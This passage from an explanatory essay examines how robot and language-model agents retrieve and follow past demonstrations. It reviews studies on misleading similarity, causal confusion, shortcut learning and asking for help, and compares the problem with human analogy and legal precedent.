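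The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time on the stacking task. Performance fell badly when they replaced the nearest neighbours with random ones, left out the differences, or combined the proposals in a way that depended on their order. Leaving out the neighbours' actions had a smaller effect, even though the method is supposed to follow demonstrations. This can happen because subtracting the difference from the neighbour's situation gives back s_q exactly, so the network can work out an action directly from s_q, as in behaviour cloning, without using the expert's action.

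DARP's success also peaked at a surprisingly large number of neighbours, around 500 in a dataset of about 4,200 recorded moments. With only a few neighbours, it did worse than behaviour cloning. Blending 500 moments is different from the way a court follows a precedent.

DARP can learn to discount a misleading neighbour, at least in some settings. Pfeifer and colleagues built a maze in which positions close together could require opposite movements. DARP reached the goal in 57% of trials and behaviour cloning in 25%. They suggest that the differences helped the network tell suitable neighbours from unsuitable ones. In Push-T, where the task of pushing a T-shaped block can be done in several ways, they gave DARP an output with several peaks, and it scored 70 against 48.

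The network can learn this only from contrasts in the demonstrations. An expert who crosses the maze shows which way to move on each side of a wall. The café owner never showed the robot two tables that differed only in whether someone was sitting there, so nothing in training teaches the network that this difference is decisive.

### Moving an old movement to a new place

An agent can also adapt a demonstration using geometry, without learning how actions should change. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes MT3, a system that retrieves one demonstration at the start of a task, aligns the robot's hand with the object, and replays the recorded movement.

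Retrieval has two stages. A program first keeps only the demonstrations whose written description names the same skill, such as "open bottle". It then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position, using an embedding of the object's three-dimensional outline. For the alignment, the program estimates the shift and rotation T_δ that would carry the demonstrated object onto the present one, and applies it to the hand's starting pose:

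T_test = T_δ · T_demo

If the new kettle stands 20 cm further to the left than in the demonstration and is rotated a quarter turn, the hand's starting position and orientation change by the same amount. The robot then repeats the recorded hand velocities without using the camera to correct them.

The researchers taught a robot 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, using one demonstration of each. It succeeded in 78.25% of trials on those tasks and in 68% of trials on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed all the other methods with 50, including a standard behaviour-cloning policy. But the gap between MT3 and the standard policy narrowed as the data grew, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the standard policy to overtake MT3 eventually, because MT3 takes each movement from a single demonstration and learns nothing from the rest.

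MT3 treats a new object as though it were the demonstrated one. That works well for wiping, stirring and picking up mugs, where small deviations are harmless. It fails when a small part of the object matters more than the overall shape. A kettle's spout is small compared with its body, so the alignment sometimes failed to account for it and turned the hand 180 degrees the wrong way. With cash registers, the system could align the overall shape but miss the card slot, whose position varied. If the right movement lies between two demonstrated ones, MT3 picks one of the two. Retrieval errors caused 22.3% of the failures on taught tasks, and alignment errors caused 23.9%.

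The similarity score also mixes two kinds of relevance. A demonstration is easier to transfer if its object was in a similar position, but its movement is more likely to be right if the object is the same. When the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over more objects, success on unfamiliar objects rose and success on the taught objects fell. The program sometimes chose a demonstration with a different object in a similar position over one with the same object in a different position.

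#### Trying the adaptation out first

*SAIL* (Sato, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2026) tests an adapted movement in a simulator before the robot makes it. SAIL keeps an archive of successful movements, each with a picture of its starting scene. For a new scene, it retrieves the movement whose picture looks most similar and gives it to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. The model writes a complete new movement, which SAIL runs in the simulator.

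The vision-language model then uses frames of the video to estimate how far the task had progressed at each point. In the next round, the model receives the failed movement with those scores and instructions to keep the parts that scored well and change the others. A search procedure decides which earlier attempt to revise. Whenever an attempt succeeds, the program adds it to the archive, so later scenes have more precedents.

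Across six simulated tasks, SAIL's average success rate was 25% with a single attempt and 73% with up to 45. To test how much the choice of demonstration mattered, Sato and colleagues varied it while limiting the search to 15 attempts. SAIL succeeded 65% of the time with the most similar demonstration, 50% with a random one from the archive, and 45% with the original demonstration every time. Giving the model three random demonstrations raised its success rate to only 53%, still below the rate with one similar demonstration. On a real arm, the method put a block into a bowl in five of six trials, but trials took nearly 11 minutes on average.

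A robot can also practise on the real task. In *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026), a robot begins by replaying the matching parts of a single demonstration. It stores the runs that succeed, then improves by trial and error, rewarded for keeping its recent camera images close to the matching stretch of the demonstration. After less than an hour of practice on each of three real tasks, it succeeded 80% of the time when the target was moved from its demonstrated position, compared with 40% for behaviour cloning. A policy that only imitated the stored successes reached 68%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 80%.

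All four methods adjust for differences between the old situation and the new one, but none has a separate step for checking whether a difference is a reason not to use the demonstration. Suppose the café robot has retrieved the recording of the owner carrying an empty white mug to the sink, but the mug in front of it is full of coffee and belongs to someone sitting at the table. Any of the four methods could end up taking the coffee away. MT3 would line the hand up with the new mug's handle and carry it off. SAIL would find a movement that gets the mug to the sink in simulation and count it as a success. ReGIL would reward the robot for resembling the demonstration. DARP does pass the difference to its network, but the network is trained to predict an action, and the method has no way to mark some differences as grounds for rejecting a neighbour.

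### Language-model agents that follow their own past

An agent built on a language model has more room to reason about a retrieved case. It receives past tasks and their solutions as text, and could in principle notice that one doesn't apply. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what such agents do in practice. They studied three:

- a health-records agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions, with four past cases as examples,
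- a driving agent that predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds, with one past case, and
- a network-security agent that identifies the type of attack from network traffic, with three past cases.

Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved task (input similarity) and how similar the agent's answer was to the retrieved answer (output similarity). The two rose together, a pattern they call experience-following. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, but the driving agent showed the same pattern on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The curves plot running averages, so they show a trend over thousands of tasks, not how closely the agent followed any particular case.

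Following a past case helps if the case was right. The researchers varied what went into memory, starting each agent with 100 or 180 cases.

| What the agent stores | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Network security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

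Storing every run produced worse results than storing no new ones, even though it gave the health-records agent about 2,400 cases to choose from instead of 100. Strict filtering more than doubled that agent's accuracy, but the filter stands in for a person who checks every run, which would be impractical in most real deployments. The choice of which runs to store barely changed the network-security agent's results, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

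#### How one mistake becomes many

Unfiltered storage does damage partly through error propagation. The agent retrieves a wrong answer, imitates it, and stores its own wrong answer, which becomes a precedent for later tasks. To isolate this effect, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored answer with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. The gap between the ordinary and corrected versions widened over successive tasks when the agent stored every run or relied on a language model to judge which runs to store, but it closed when the filtering was strict.

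A stored case can be a bad precedent even when its answer is correct. Xiong and colleagues found cases that kept being retrieved for similar-looking tasks but whose answers had little in common with what the agent then produced. They call this misaligned experience replay. To correct it, they track how well the agent does each time it retrieves a case, and delete the case if the average is poor after about five uses. With strict checking, this raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network-security agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, however, the same rule lowered the network-security agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%.

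Deletion is a crude way to deal with irrelevant cases. The rule deletes a case based on whether it has helped on average, not whether it applies to the current task, and only after several poor results. The case is then unavailable for every future task, including any for which it would have been exactly right.

#### What later work found

More recent studies confirm that retrieval helps a great deal when the store contains relevant cases. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Without extra training, Ministral 3-8B completed 4.5% of tasks with no retrieved runs in its prompt and 64.2% with four.

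The researchers also split the types of task into easy and hard. The same model completed 65.0% of the hard tasks with the full store but 7.1% with a store that held only easy types, although it still received the four closest runs every time. Retrieving more precedents could also lower the success rate. On the hard tasks of a science simulation, with a store of hard runs only, it fell from 18.0% with one retrieved run to 15.4% with two and 13.0% with four.

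Models can learn to use precedents better. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral on the easy ALFWorld tasks and then tested it on the hard ones.

| Fine-tuning | Retrieval during the test | Hard tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieved runs | no | 34.4 |
| Without retrieved runs | yes | 67.2 |
| With retrieved runs in the prompt | yes | 88.5 |

The model fine-tuned with retrieved runs also did better on a second attempt when its memory held only its own first attempt, although all 61 first attempts had failed. This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong answers lead to more wrong answers. Labelling may explain the difference, because Ferraz and colleagues' prompt separates successful runs from failed ones where that information is available, whereas Xiong and colleagues' agents received bad runs as ordinary examples. On the science tasks, however, the model did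 worse when given its own failed attempts.

Retrieved cases can also mislead an agent in an unfamiliar domain. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on airline customer service, a domain missing from their memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent scored 0.32 with no memory and 0.26 when retrieving whole past runs by similarity. LifeMem, which groups past runs by the sequence of steps they share and summarises each group as a written skill, scored 0.38. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent scored slightly higher when retrieving whole runs (0.40) than with no memory (0.38), so a stronger model may be better at ignoring an unsuitable precedent. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they don't establish how closely today's strongest models follow what they retrieve.

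### Declining to follow any demonstration

If no demonstration fits, the agent first has to detect this. It can then stop, hand over control, or ask a person what to do.

The simplest test is a distance threshold, where the agent declines if its present situation is further than some limit from every stored one. An engineer can set the limit by measuring the distance from each demonstrated situation to the nearest one in another demonstration, then choosing a value that nearly all of these distances fall below. With a density threshold, the agent estimates how common situations like the present one are in the demonstrations and declines if the estimate is too low. Either test should catch gross mismatches, such as a picture of a cat shown to a cup-grasping policy.

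Thresholds also produce false alarms. Suppose the limit is the density that 99% of the demonstrated moments exceed, so 1% of the demonstrator's own moments would trigger an alarm. If a task takes 200 steps and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal run would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Consecutive moments are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but an engineer would still want to require several alarms in a row.

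Pfeifer and colleagues used this 1% cut-off to study six runs in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. In all six, the situation was below the cut-off when the two policies' outcomes diverged, but its differences from the retrieved neighbours were still of a familiar kind. A robot that stopped at the cut-off would therefore have stopped in runs that DARP went on to complete. It would have continued if it had tested whether the differences were familiar instead of whether the situation was. Because the researchers picked runs that DARP completed, the six runs don't show how often stopping would have prevented an accident.

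#### Why a familiar-looking case gets through

Missed alarms are worse than false alarms, and a distance threshold misses the cases in which a feature with a low weight changes what the robot should do. The café robot in the earlier example gives colour and side a weight of 4 each, and contents and seat a weight of 1 each. Suppose it finds two mugs, both on the left of the table.

| New case | Distance to the nearest demonstration | What the robot should do | With a threshold of 3 |
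|---|---|---|---|
| White, full, someone seated | 2 | leave it | carries it to the sink |
| Blue, empty, nobody seated | 4 | carry it to the sink | stops and asks |

The robot asks for help with the mug it could safely have cleared, and takes away the one somebody is drinking from. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because any limit strict enough to reject a distance of 2 also rejects a distance of 4. The threshold uses the same distances as the retrieval step, so a feature with too little weight in choosing the precedent also has too little weight in deciding when to ask for help.

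In the extreme case, the decisive feature doesn't appear in the embedding at all, and the distance can be zero. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and can remain close in meaning to the current question. If the café switches from washing mugs in the sink to using a machine, every stored demonstration of clearing a table looks as relevant as before.

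#### Watching for failure

Another approach is to monitor the agent as it acts. A failure detector uses camera images, the policy's outputs or a record of the run, and raises an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. MT3 has no such check during the replay, but beforehand a person can view the estimated alignment as an overlay of the two objects' outlines and stop the robot if they don't match.

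Automatic judges can be very lenient. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment with the health-records agent, a run went into memory if the language model signaled that it had finished the task. Roughly 1,780 of some 2,400 runs passed, although the agent answered only 31% of the questions correctly. Even if every correct run passed, well over half of the accepted runs must have been wrong.

Even a perfect failure detector would not catch a robot choosing the wrong task, because it checks only whether the robot is carrying out the task properly. If the robot wrongly chooses to put a mug in the sink, the detector would register a success when the mug arrives there unbroken.

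#### Asking when plausible rules disagree

An agent can get closer to the real question by considering several explanations of what the demonstrator was doing. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, work out a formal version of this idea. Their agent maintains many candidate models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each as it observes more actions. To choose an action, it considers the models that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it:

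p(a) = min over plausible models m of π_m(a | history)

If the models disagree, these minimum values add up to less than 1. The agent uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose two models of the café owner are still plausible. In one, the owner clears white mugs, and in the other, the owner clears mugs where nobody is sitting. In both, the owner follows the rule 95% of the time.

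| Case | Carry: first model, second model | Leave: first model, second model | Carry | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, nobody seated | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| White mug, someone seated | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Because the plausible models make different predictions about the occupied seat, the agent asks about it even if the two cases are close in an embedding. Each answer lowers the probability of the models that predicted wrongly, and the agent asks less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remain unlikely, within a bound, when the agent acts. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models of the demonstrator is correct.

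No robot can work through every possible model of a person. A practical substitute is to train several networks on the same demonstrations and have the robot decline to act when their outputs differ too much. But networks with the same design and data tend to learn the same shortcuts. If colour is the easiest feature to learn, all of them may learn to clear white mugs, including one that is still full. And no set of models can disagree over a feature that the camera doesn't record.

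When the agent asks a question, the answer can be more useful than many ordinary demonstrations. For example, either answer about the full white mug would eliminate half of the rules that fit the café owner's first two recordings.

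## When surface resemblance misleads

Suppose the café owner records demonstrations at forty more tables. Twenty have an empty mug and nobody seated, and the owner carries each mug to the sink. The other twenty have a full mug and a customer, and the owner leaves each mug alone. The robot now has plenty of data, but the data doesn't show whether the owner was responding to the coffee or to the customer.

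| Situation | Contents | Seat | Rule 1: leave full mugs | Rule 2: leave mugs at occupied seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 recordings | empty | nobody seated | carry | carry |
| 20 recordings | full | someone seated | leave | leave |
| Customer has gone to fetch sugar | full | nobody seated | leave | carry |
| Customer has finished and is reading | empty | someone seated | carry | leave |

Behaviour cloning cannot choose between these rules, because each recorded action is equally probable under both. Testing on ten held-back recordings doesn't help, because full mugs and occupied seats always occur together in those too. Two other rules fit the recordings: leave a mug if it is full or someone is seated, and leave it only if both are true. Narrowing the four rules down to one requires both of the last two rows.

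When the data don't determine which feature a policy should rely on, training tends to favour the one that is easier to learn. Tong, Chen and colleagues make this point in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025). A policy may rely on a background texture that always accompanied an object, even if the object's shape and position predict the right action better. In the café, a seated person may be easier to learn as a feature than the coffee in a mug, because the person covers thousands of pixels and the coffee covers very few.

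A simple network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results shows how this works. The seat input is +2 or −2, the contents input is +1 or −1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so while the two features vary together, the seat's weight stays twice as large as the contents' weight. The seat therefore contributes 2 × 2 = 4 times as much to the output as the contents do. When the customer goes to fetch sugar, the full mug moves the output one unit towards "leave" and the empty seat moves it four units towards "carry", so the robot takes the coffee.

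The owner could prevent this by recording a table where only one of the two features is present. If such tables are rare, the engineer can create one by putting a full mug at an empty seat and watching what the owner does. This intervention can reveal things that observation alone can't. In *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues compare a model in which rain makes a pavement slippery with one in which a slippery pavement causes rain. Both imply the same pattern of statistical independence, but the second wrongly predicts that hosing down the pavement would affect whether it rains. The owner could also explain why the full mugs stayed on the table.

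### The brake light

The best-known account of this problem in imitation learning, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), gives a hypothetical example of two networks learning to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but when it drives by itself, the light never comes on because nothing has pressed the brake.

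A feature can correlate with an action because the action causes the feature. Imitation learning is especially prone to this, since an expert's previous action affects both the current sensor readings and the expert's next action. Once the agent takes over, its own actions replace the expert's, and the correlation can disappear.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. They gave one set of policies the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number in a corner of the screen. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings and worse at playing.

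They also cite an earlier study of driving in a video game, in which some policies received the car's recent path as well as the current view. The policies with the path predicted held-out actions better, but they covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the distance is the stronger evidence.

#### Finding the causes by trying them out

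Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the features, then find out which subset to use. A mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, switches each feature on or off:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of features, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. During training, the program picks masks at random, so the network learns a policy for each mask.

Thirty features allow about a billion masks, too many to test individually. The program therefore scores each feature by linear regression from the masks it has tried, and tries promising masks more often. It can evaluate a mask by running the policy and recording the total reward. Or it can find the situations where differently masked policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

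On the hill and hopping tasks, running the policies identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other game, running them raised the score to that of a policy without the distracting number. Asking the expert also worked on the hill and hopping tasks, and took far fewer questions than a standard method that asks about whatever situations the learner reaches. It didn't work on the Atari games, possibly because agreeing with the expert doesn't reliably lead to a high score.

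The method uses information that the demonstrations lack, either rewards or an expert's answers, and it needs a separate number for each feature. When the researchers scrambled the three inputs of the hill task so that each number mixed several features, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. An ordinary image embedding may mix features in the same way. The planted distractions were artificial, so these tests don't show how well the search would work on a real robot.

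### Robots that recognise the room

The same fault appears even in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three such policies in a simulator, telling them to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

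The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera positions and short list of tasks. A network can learn to recognise the dataset from the background and guess the task from the dataset, without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets and found much less visual variety within each than in ordinary image collections, and very little visual overlap between them, but the instructions were fairly similar across datasets. Because the datasets differ more in appearance than in wording, the visual cue is easier to learn.

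They measure how closely a task u and a camera view v go together with

2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is the number of bits needed to specify the task or the view, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The result is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or views in common, and no link between task and view inside either one, it equals

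4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of views within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third. The view still identifies the dataset, though, so it still rules out half the tasks.

Overlap between the datasets can stop the view from being a clue to the task, but only if the proportions are similar. The researchers' formula for overlapping datasets is too optimistic because it gives a correlation of zero once every task and view appears in both. Suppose 90% of one dataset's recordings show carrying and 90% have a left-hand view, while each figure is 10% in the other dataset. Every task and view appears in both, yet 82% of all left-view recordings show carrying.

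#### One object seen from both sides

In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on pairs of datasets, each with its own range of camera views and its own object positions, then tested the policies with the views swapped. More variety within each dataset and smaller differences between the two datasets generally weakened the shortcut. But when they increased the number of views from two to ten by giving every task its own view, one policy's success rate under swapped views fell to zero, because each view now identified a single task.

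Researchers fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on a real arm. One camera recorded the demonstrations for one object and instruction, and a second camera recorded those for another. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that went with the camera instead of the one in the instruction. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75%, and the policy stopped doing the wrong task. Generating artificial images of the original recordings from the other camera's position instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

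Even with the third object added, the policy had no recording of either original object from the other camera, so a rule that used the camera for those two and the instruction for the third would still have fitted all the data. That rule is more complicated than always following the instruction, and the network didn't learn it. An engineer may therefore not need to fill in every missing combination, provided the new data make the right rule easier to learn. Tong and colleagues found that adding too many artificial images can outweigh the real recordings and make the policy less stable, so the proportion needs tuning.

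### Training an encoder to ignore the view

Another approach is to change what the encoder treats as similar. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, take a clip and alter its camera angle, background, camera settings or image quality. They train a "task encoder" to give the altered versions similar embeddings, using the loss

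−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z, z_k)/τ) ]

Here z is a clip's embedding, z⁺ belongs to another version of the same clip, the z_k belong to all the candidate clips in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from others. A "domain encoder" learns the reverse, matching different clips that share the same alteration. The robot's policy then learns to predict the task embedding of the next few moments and uses the prediction in choosing its action. The researchers call the method DILL.

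They repeated the swapped-view test in simulation:

| Policy | Did the requested task | Did the task associated with the view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 0% | 73% |
| Predicts the future with an ordinary video encoder | 0% | 65% |
| Predicts the future with the task encoder | 44% | 6% |
| Full DILL | 58% | 5% |

Predicting the future was not enough, because an ordinary video encoder also represents the camera angle. On a real robot arm, with target colours and viewpoints swapped, DILL followed the command 80% of the time and behaviour cloning 30%. A version that used the task embedding of the present moment reached 83%, so the improvement seems to come from the encoder.

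Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise. DILL succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the best competing method, OpenVLA-OFT. Ordinary behaviour cloning trained on the same altered data reached only 38.2%, so the extra variety in the data doesn't explain the gain.

The average combines conditions that favor different methods, however. DILL did better when the camera was moved (68% success against 10% for OpenVLA-OFT) and when the images were noisy (69% against 50%). OpenVLA-OFT did better when the background was changed (94% against 70% for DILL) and on the unaltered tasks (95% against 82%). Someone with a fixed camera and clear images would therefore do better with OpenVLA-OFT.

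The researchers decided which features were irrelevant when they chose the alterations, so DILL doesn't discover this itself. They acknowledge that a background can be incidental in one setting and part of the task in another. The method also doesn't cover other misleading cues, such as the wording of instructions or a demonstrator's personal style.

### A tag that triggers a search

Language-model agents can pick up similar habits. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use web search and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, rather than imitation learning, but the training signal has the same gap as behaviour cloning because it scores the agent's output and not its reason for choosing a tool.

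The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then added the tag to school-level maths problems, where searching is useless. The agent searched on 40.1% of them with the tag and on 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was similar with and without the tag (83.0% and 84.4%), so someone checking only the answers would probably have missed the unnecessary searches.

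Yang and colleagues tested another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, and varied how reliably it appeared with the factual questions. The cue raised the search rate on harder maths problems by 12 to 22 percentage points when the two matched at least 80% of the time, but by at most 2 points when they matched 70% of the time or less. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

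Factors other than the strength of the correlation in the data also affect whether a cue misleads the agent. When the researchers put code-like tags on the maths problems, the agent didn't use Python needlessly on the main set of factual questions. It had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so it may not have had a reliable habit for the tag to trigger. When the tags were on the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by 3.5 points at most. A cue apparently has more effect if the model already associates it with the tool, so a pretrained agent can find some irrelevant features easier to learn than others even before it sees any demonstrations.

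The researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This in effect supplied the standard of relevance the agent had lacked, and its needless searches fell to almost zero.

### Similar in what respect?

The two encoders in DILL measure different kinds of similarity, so their scores for the same pair of clips can differ without either being wrong. For pairs showing the same action under different visual conditions, the task encoder gave an average similarity of 0.88 and the domain encoder 0.34. For pairs showing different actions under the same conditions, the averages were 0.35 and 0.94, respectively.

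In the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, Goodman, 2020). His central claim was that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respect.

Counting shared properties may not show which demonstration is the closer match. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so that being red is membership of the class of red things. If any collection counts as a class, then any two things in a world of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) classes. If a world contains only the white mug from demonstration A, the blue mug from demonstration B and the new mug, the new mug shares two classes with A's mug, which are the pair they form and the class of all three. It also shares two with B's mug, so counting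 always gives a tie.

Goodman argues that the importance of a property varies with circumstances and interests. This is his reply to the objection that most of these classes aren't real properties and that only important ones should count. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about where they are going. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why.

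He applies the same reasoning to prediction. Any new point on a graph resembles the earlier points in some way, because a curve can be drawn through all of them. Saying that the future will resemble the past therefore doesn't predict anything in particular. Likewise, the café robot will be acting consistently with the forty recordings whether it carries the mug or leaves it.

Goodman also argues that similarity becomes redundant once someone names the respect in which things are similar. Saying that two mugs are similar in being full just means that both are full. This seems too strong for a situation with many features, where a similarity score is a useful way to combine them. Psychologists have since built precise models in which the features and their weights change with the context. Similarity is not hopelessly vague in these models, but the features and weights have to be supplied as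 inputs, so the models don't explain how to decide which features are relevant.

### What people recall and what they find useful

People have a related difficulty. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

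About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. For some students, the story matched to Karla's had similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers to win his promise of safety, and he then shoots her with an arrow that carries them. Others read a story with the same plot as Karla's but different characters, in which a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers its neighbour the computers it wanted, and receives a promise of peace. The students then rated how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

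| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled (%) | Soundness of the match (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Events and kinds of character | 78 | 2.80 |
| Events and plot | 44 | 4.40 |
| Events only | 25 | 2.74 |

Similar characters did the most to remind students of an old story, but the students rated those matches much less sound than the ones that shared a plot. The instructions had warned them against superficial resemblances, which could have influenced the ratings. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in a second experiment, and their overall finding across the studies was the same. In a further study, people could pick out the story with the matching plot when given a choice, which ruled out simple forgetting.

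The paper also reviews earlier experiments with a medical puzzle, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people solved it unaided. About 30% solved it after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort from several roads, and about 75% did when they were also given a hint that the story might be relevant. Most of those who failed without the hint had the right precedent in memory but didn't think of it.

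Knowledge of the subject helps people judge whether a problem they recall is relevant more than it helps them recall a relevant one. In another study that the paper reviews, expert mathematicians often began by recalling superficially similar problems, much as novices did, but rejected them faster. In one experiment, though, participants sometimes rated a maths problem with a similar story as more useful than one with the same underlying structure, perhaps because they didn't know enough maths to see the structure.

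Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) built a computer model with two corresponding steps. A quick comparison retrieves several candidates, and a slower one checks how well their relations match the new case. Most retrieval systems for robots have only the quick step. The experiment in which a language model chose among retrieved videos added something like the slow step, and success rose, although the experiment covered very few choices. But the second step can choose only from what the first returns, so a quick search based on mugs won't find a recording of the owner leaving a half-eaten cake for someone who has gone to take a phone call, even though the reason for leaving it is the same.

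### When appearance is a good guide

Still, things that look alike are usually alike in the ways that matter. Forbus, Gentner and Law point out that many remindings are mundane, "as when a bicycle reminds one of another bicycle". A robot that has learned to hold one mug by its handle will usually be right to hold a similar mug the same way, because the grip depends on the mug's visible shape.

Appearance can even be the better guide if the relevant feature is hard to detect. Suppose the café robot identifies occupied seats correctly 99% of the time but can tell whether a mug is full only 80% of the time. If occupied seats and full mugs go together at 95% of tables, relying on the seat will give the right answer about the mug at roughly 94% of tables, compared with 80% for looking at the mug itself. If customers start sitting over empty mugs, so that the two agree at only 70% of tables, that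 94% falls to about 70%. The type of mistake also matters, because leaving an empty mug on the table causes less trouble than removing somebody's drink.

Surface resemblance is a reliable guide as long as the correlation between surface features and the right action in the demonstrations continues where the agent works. It is most reliable when the correlation has a stable cause, as with the shape of a handle and the way to grip it, and least reliable when the correlation came from how someone collected the data. For example, the position of a camera in a laboratory has no lasting connection with the task recorded there.

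### Where to expect trouble

A similarity metric is most likely to mislead when two features nearly always occur together in the demonstrations, the irrelevant one contributes more to the distance, and the agent then meets cases where they don't occur together. An engineer can check for the first condition before training by making a two-by-two table for each pair of yes-or-no features and looking for empty cells. Ten features make 45 tables. In the café recordings, the table for contents and seat has two empty cells, and the customer who went to fetch sugar falls into one of them. The check covers only the features that have been listed, so if the data come from several places, the source should be listed too.

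Inputs that record the agent's own recent actions are especially suspect, because the correlation may break as soon as the agent takes control, even if the surroundings stay the same. Held-out demonstrations won't reveal the problem, since the expert produced those too. The engineer has to run the agent or test it on cases designed to break the correlation, as Xing and colleagues did when they swapped the cameras.

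Image embeddings also represent relations poorly. Whether a mug belongs to someone who is coming back depends on the person, the mug and what happened a few minutes earlier, and an embedding of a single image may represent none of that.

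## What following and distinguishing a precedent mean in law

An agent that retrieves the closest demonstration usually acts on it, whatever differences remain. A common-law court must address such differences openly. When a binding precedent covers a new case, the court must either follow it by reaching the same result or distinguish it by naming a difference that justifies another result.

This duty rests on practical rather than theoretical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it, such as who the judges were and how much time and evidence they had, are good reasons to believe it correct. A later court can use it as evidence and drop it when better evidence turns up. A decision has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is, so that later courts must apply it even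 if they think it was a mistake.

English judges once claimed more freedom to depart from earlier decisions. *Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt, 2024) cites Chief Justice Sir John Vaughan, who wrote in 1672 that a judge should not repeat a decision he believed mistaken, because one injustice did not justify another. The strict doctrine took hold only in the nineteenth century, as Parliament created a clear hierarchy of appeal courts.

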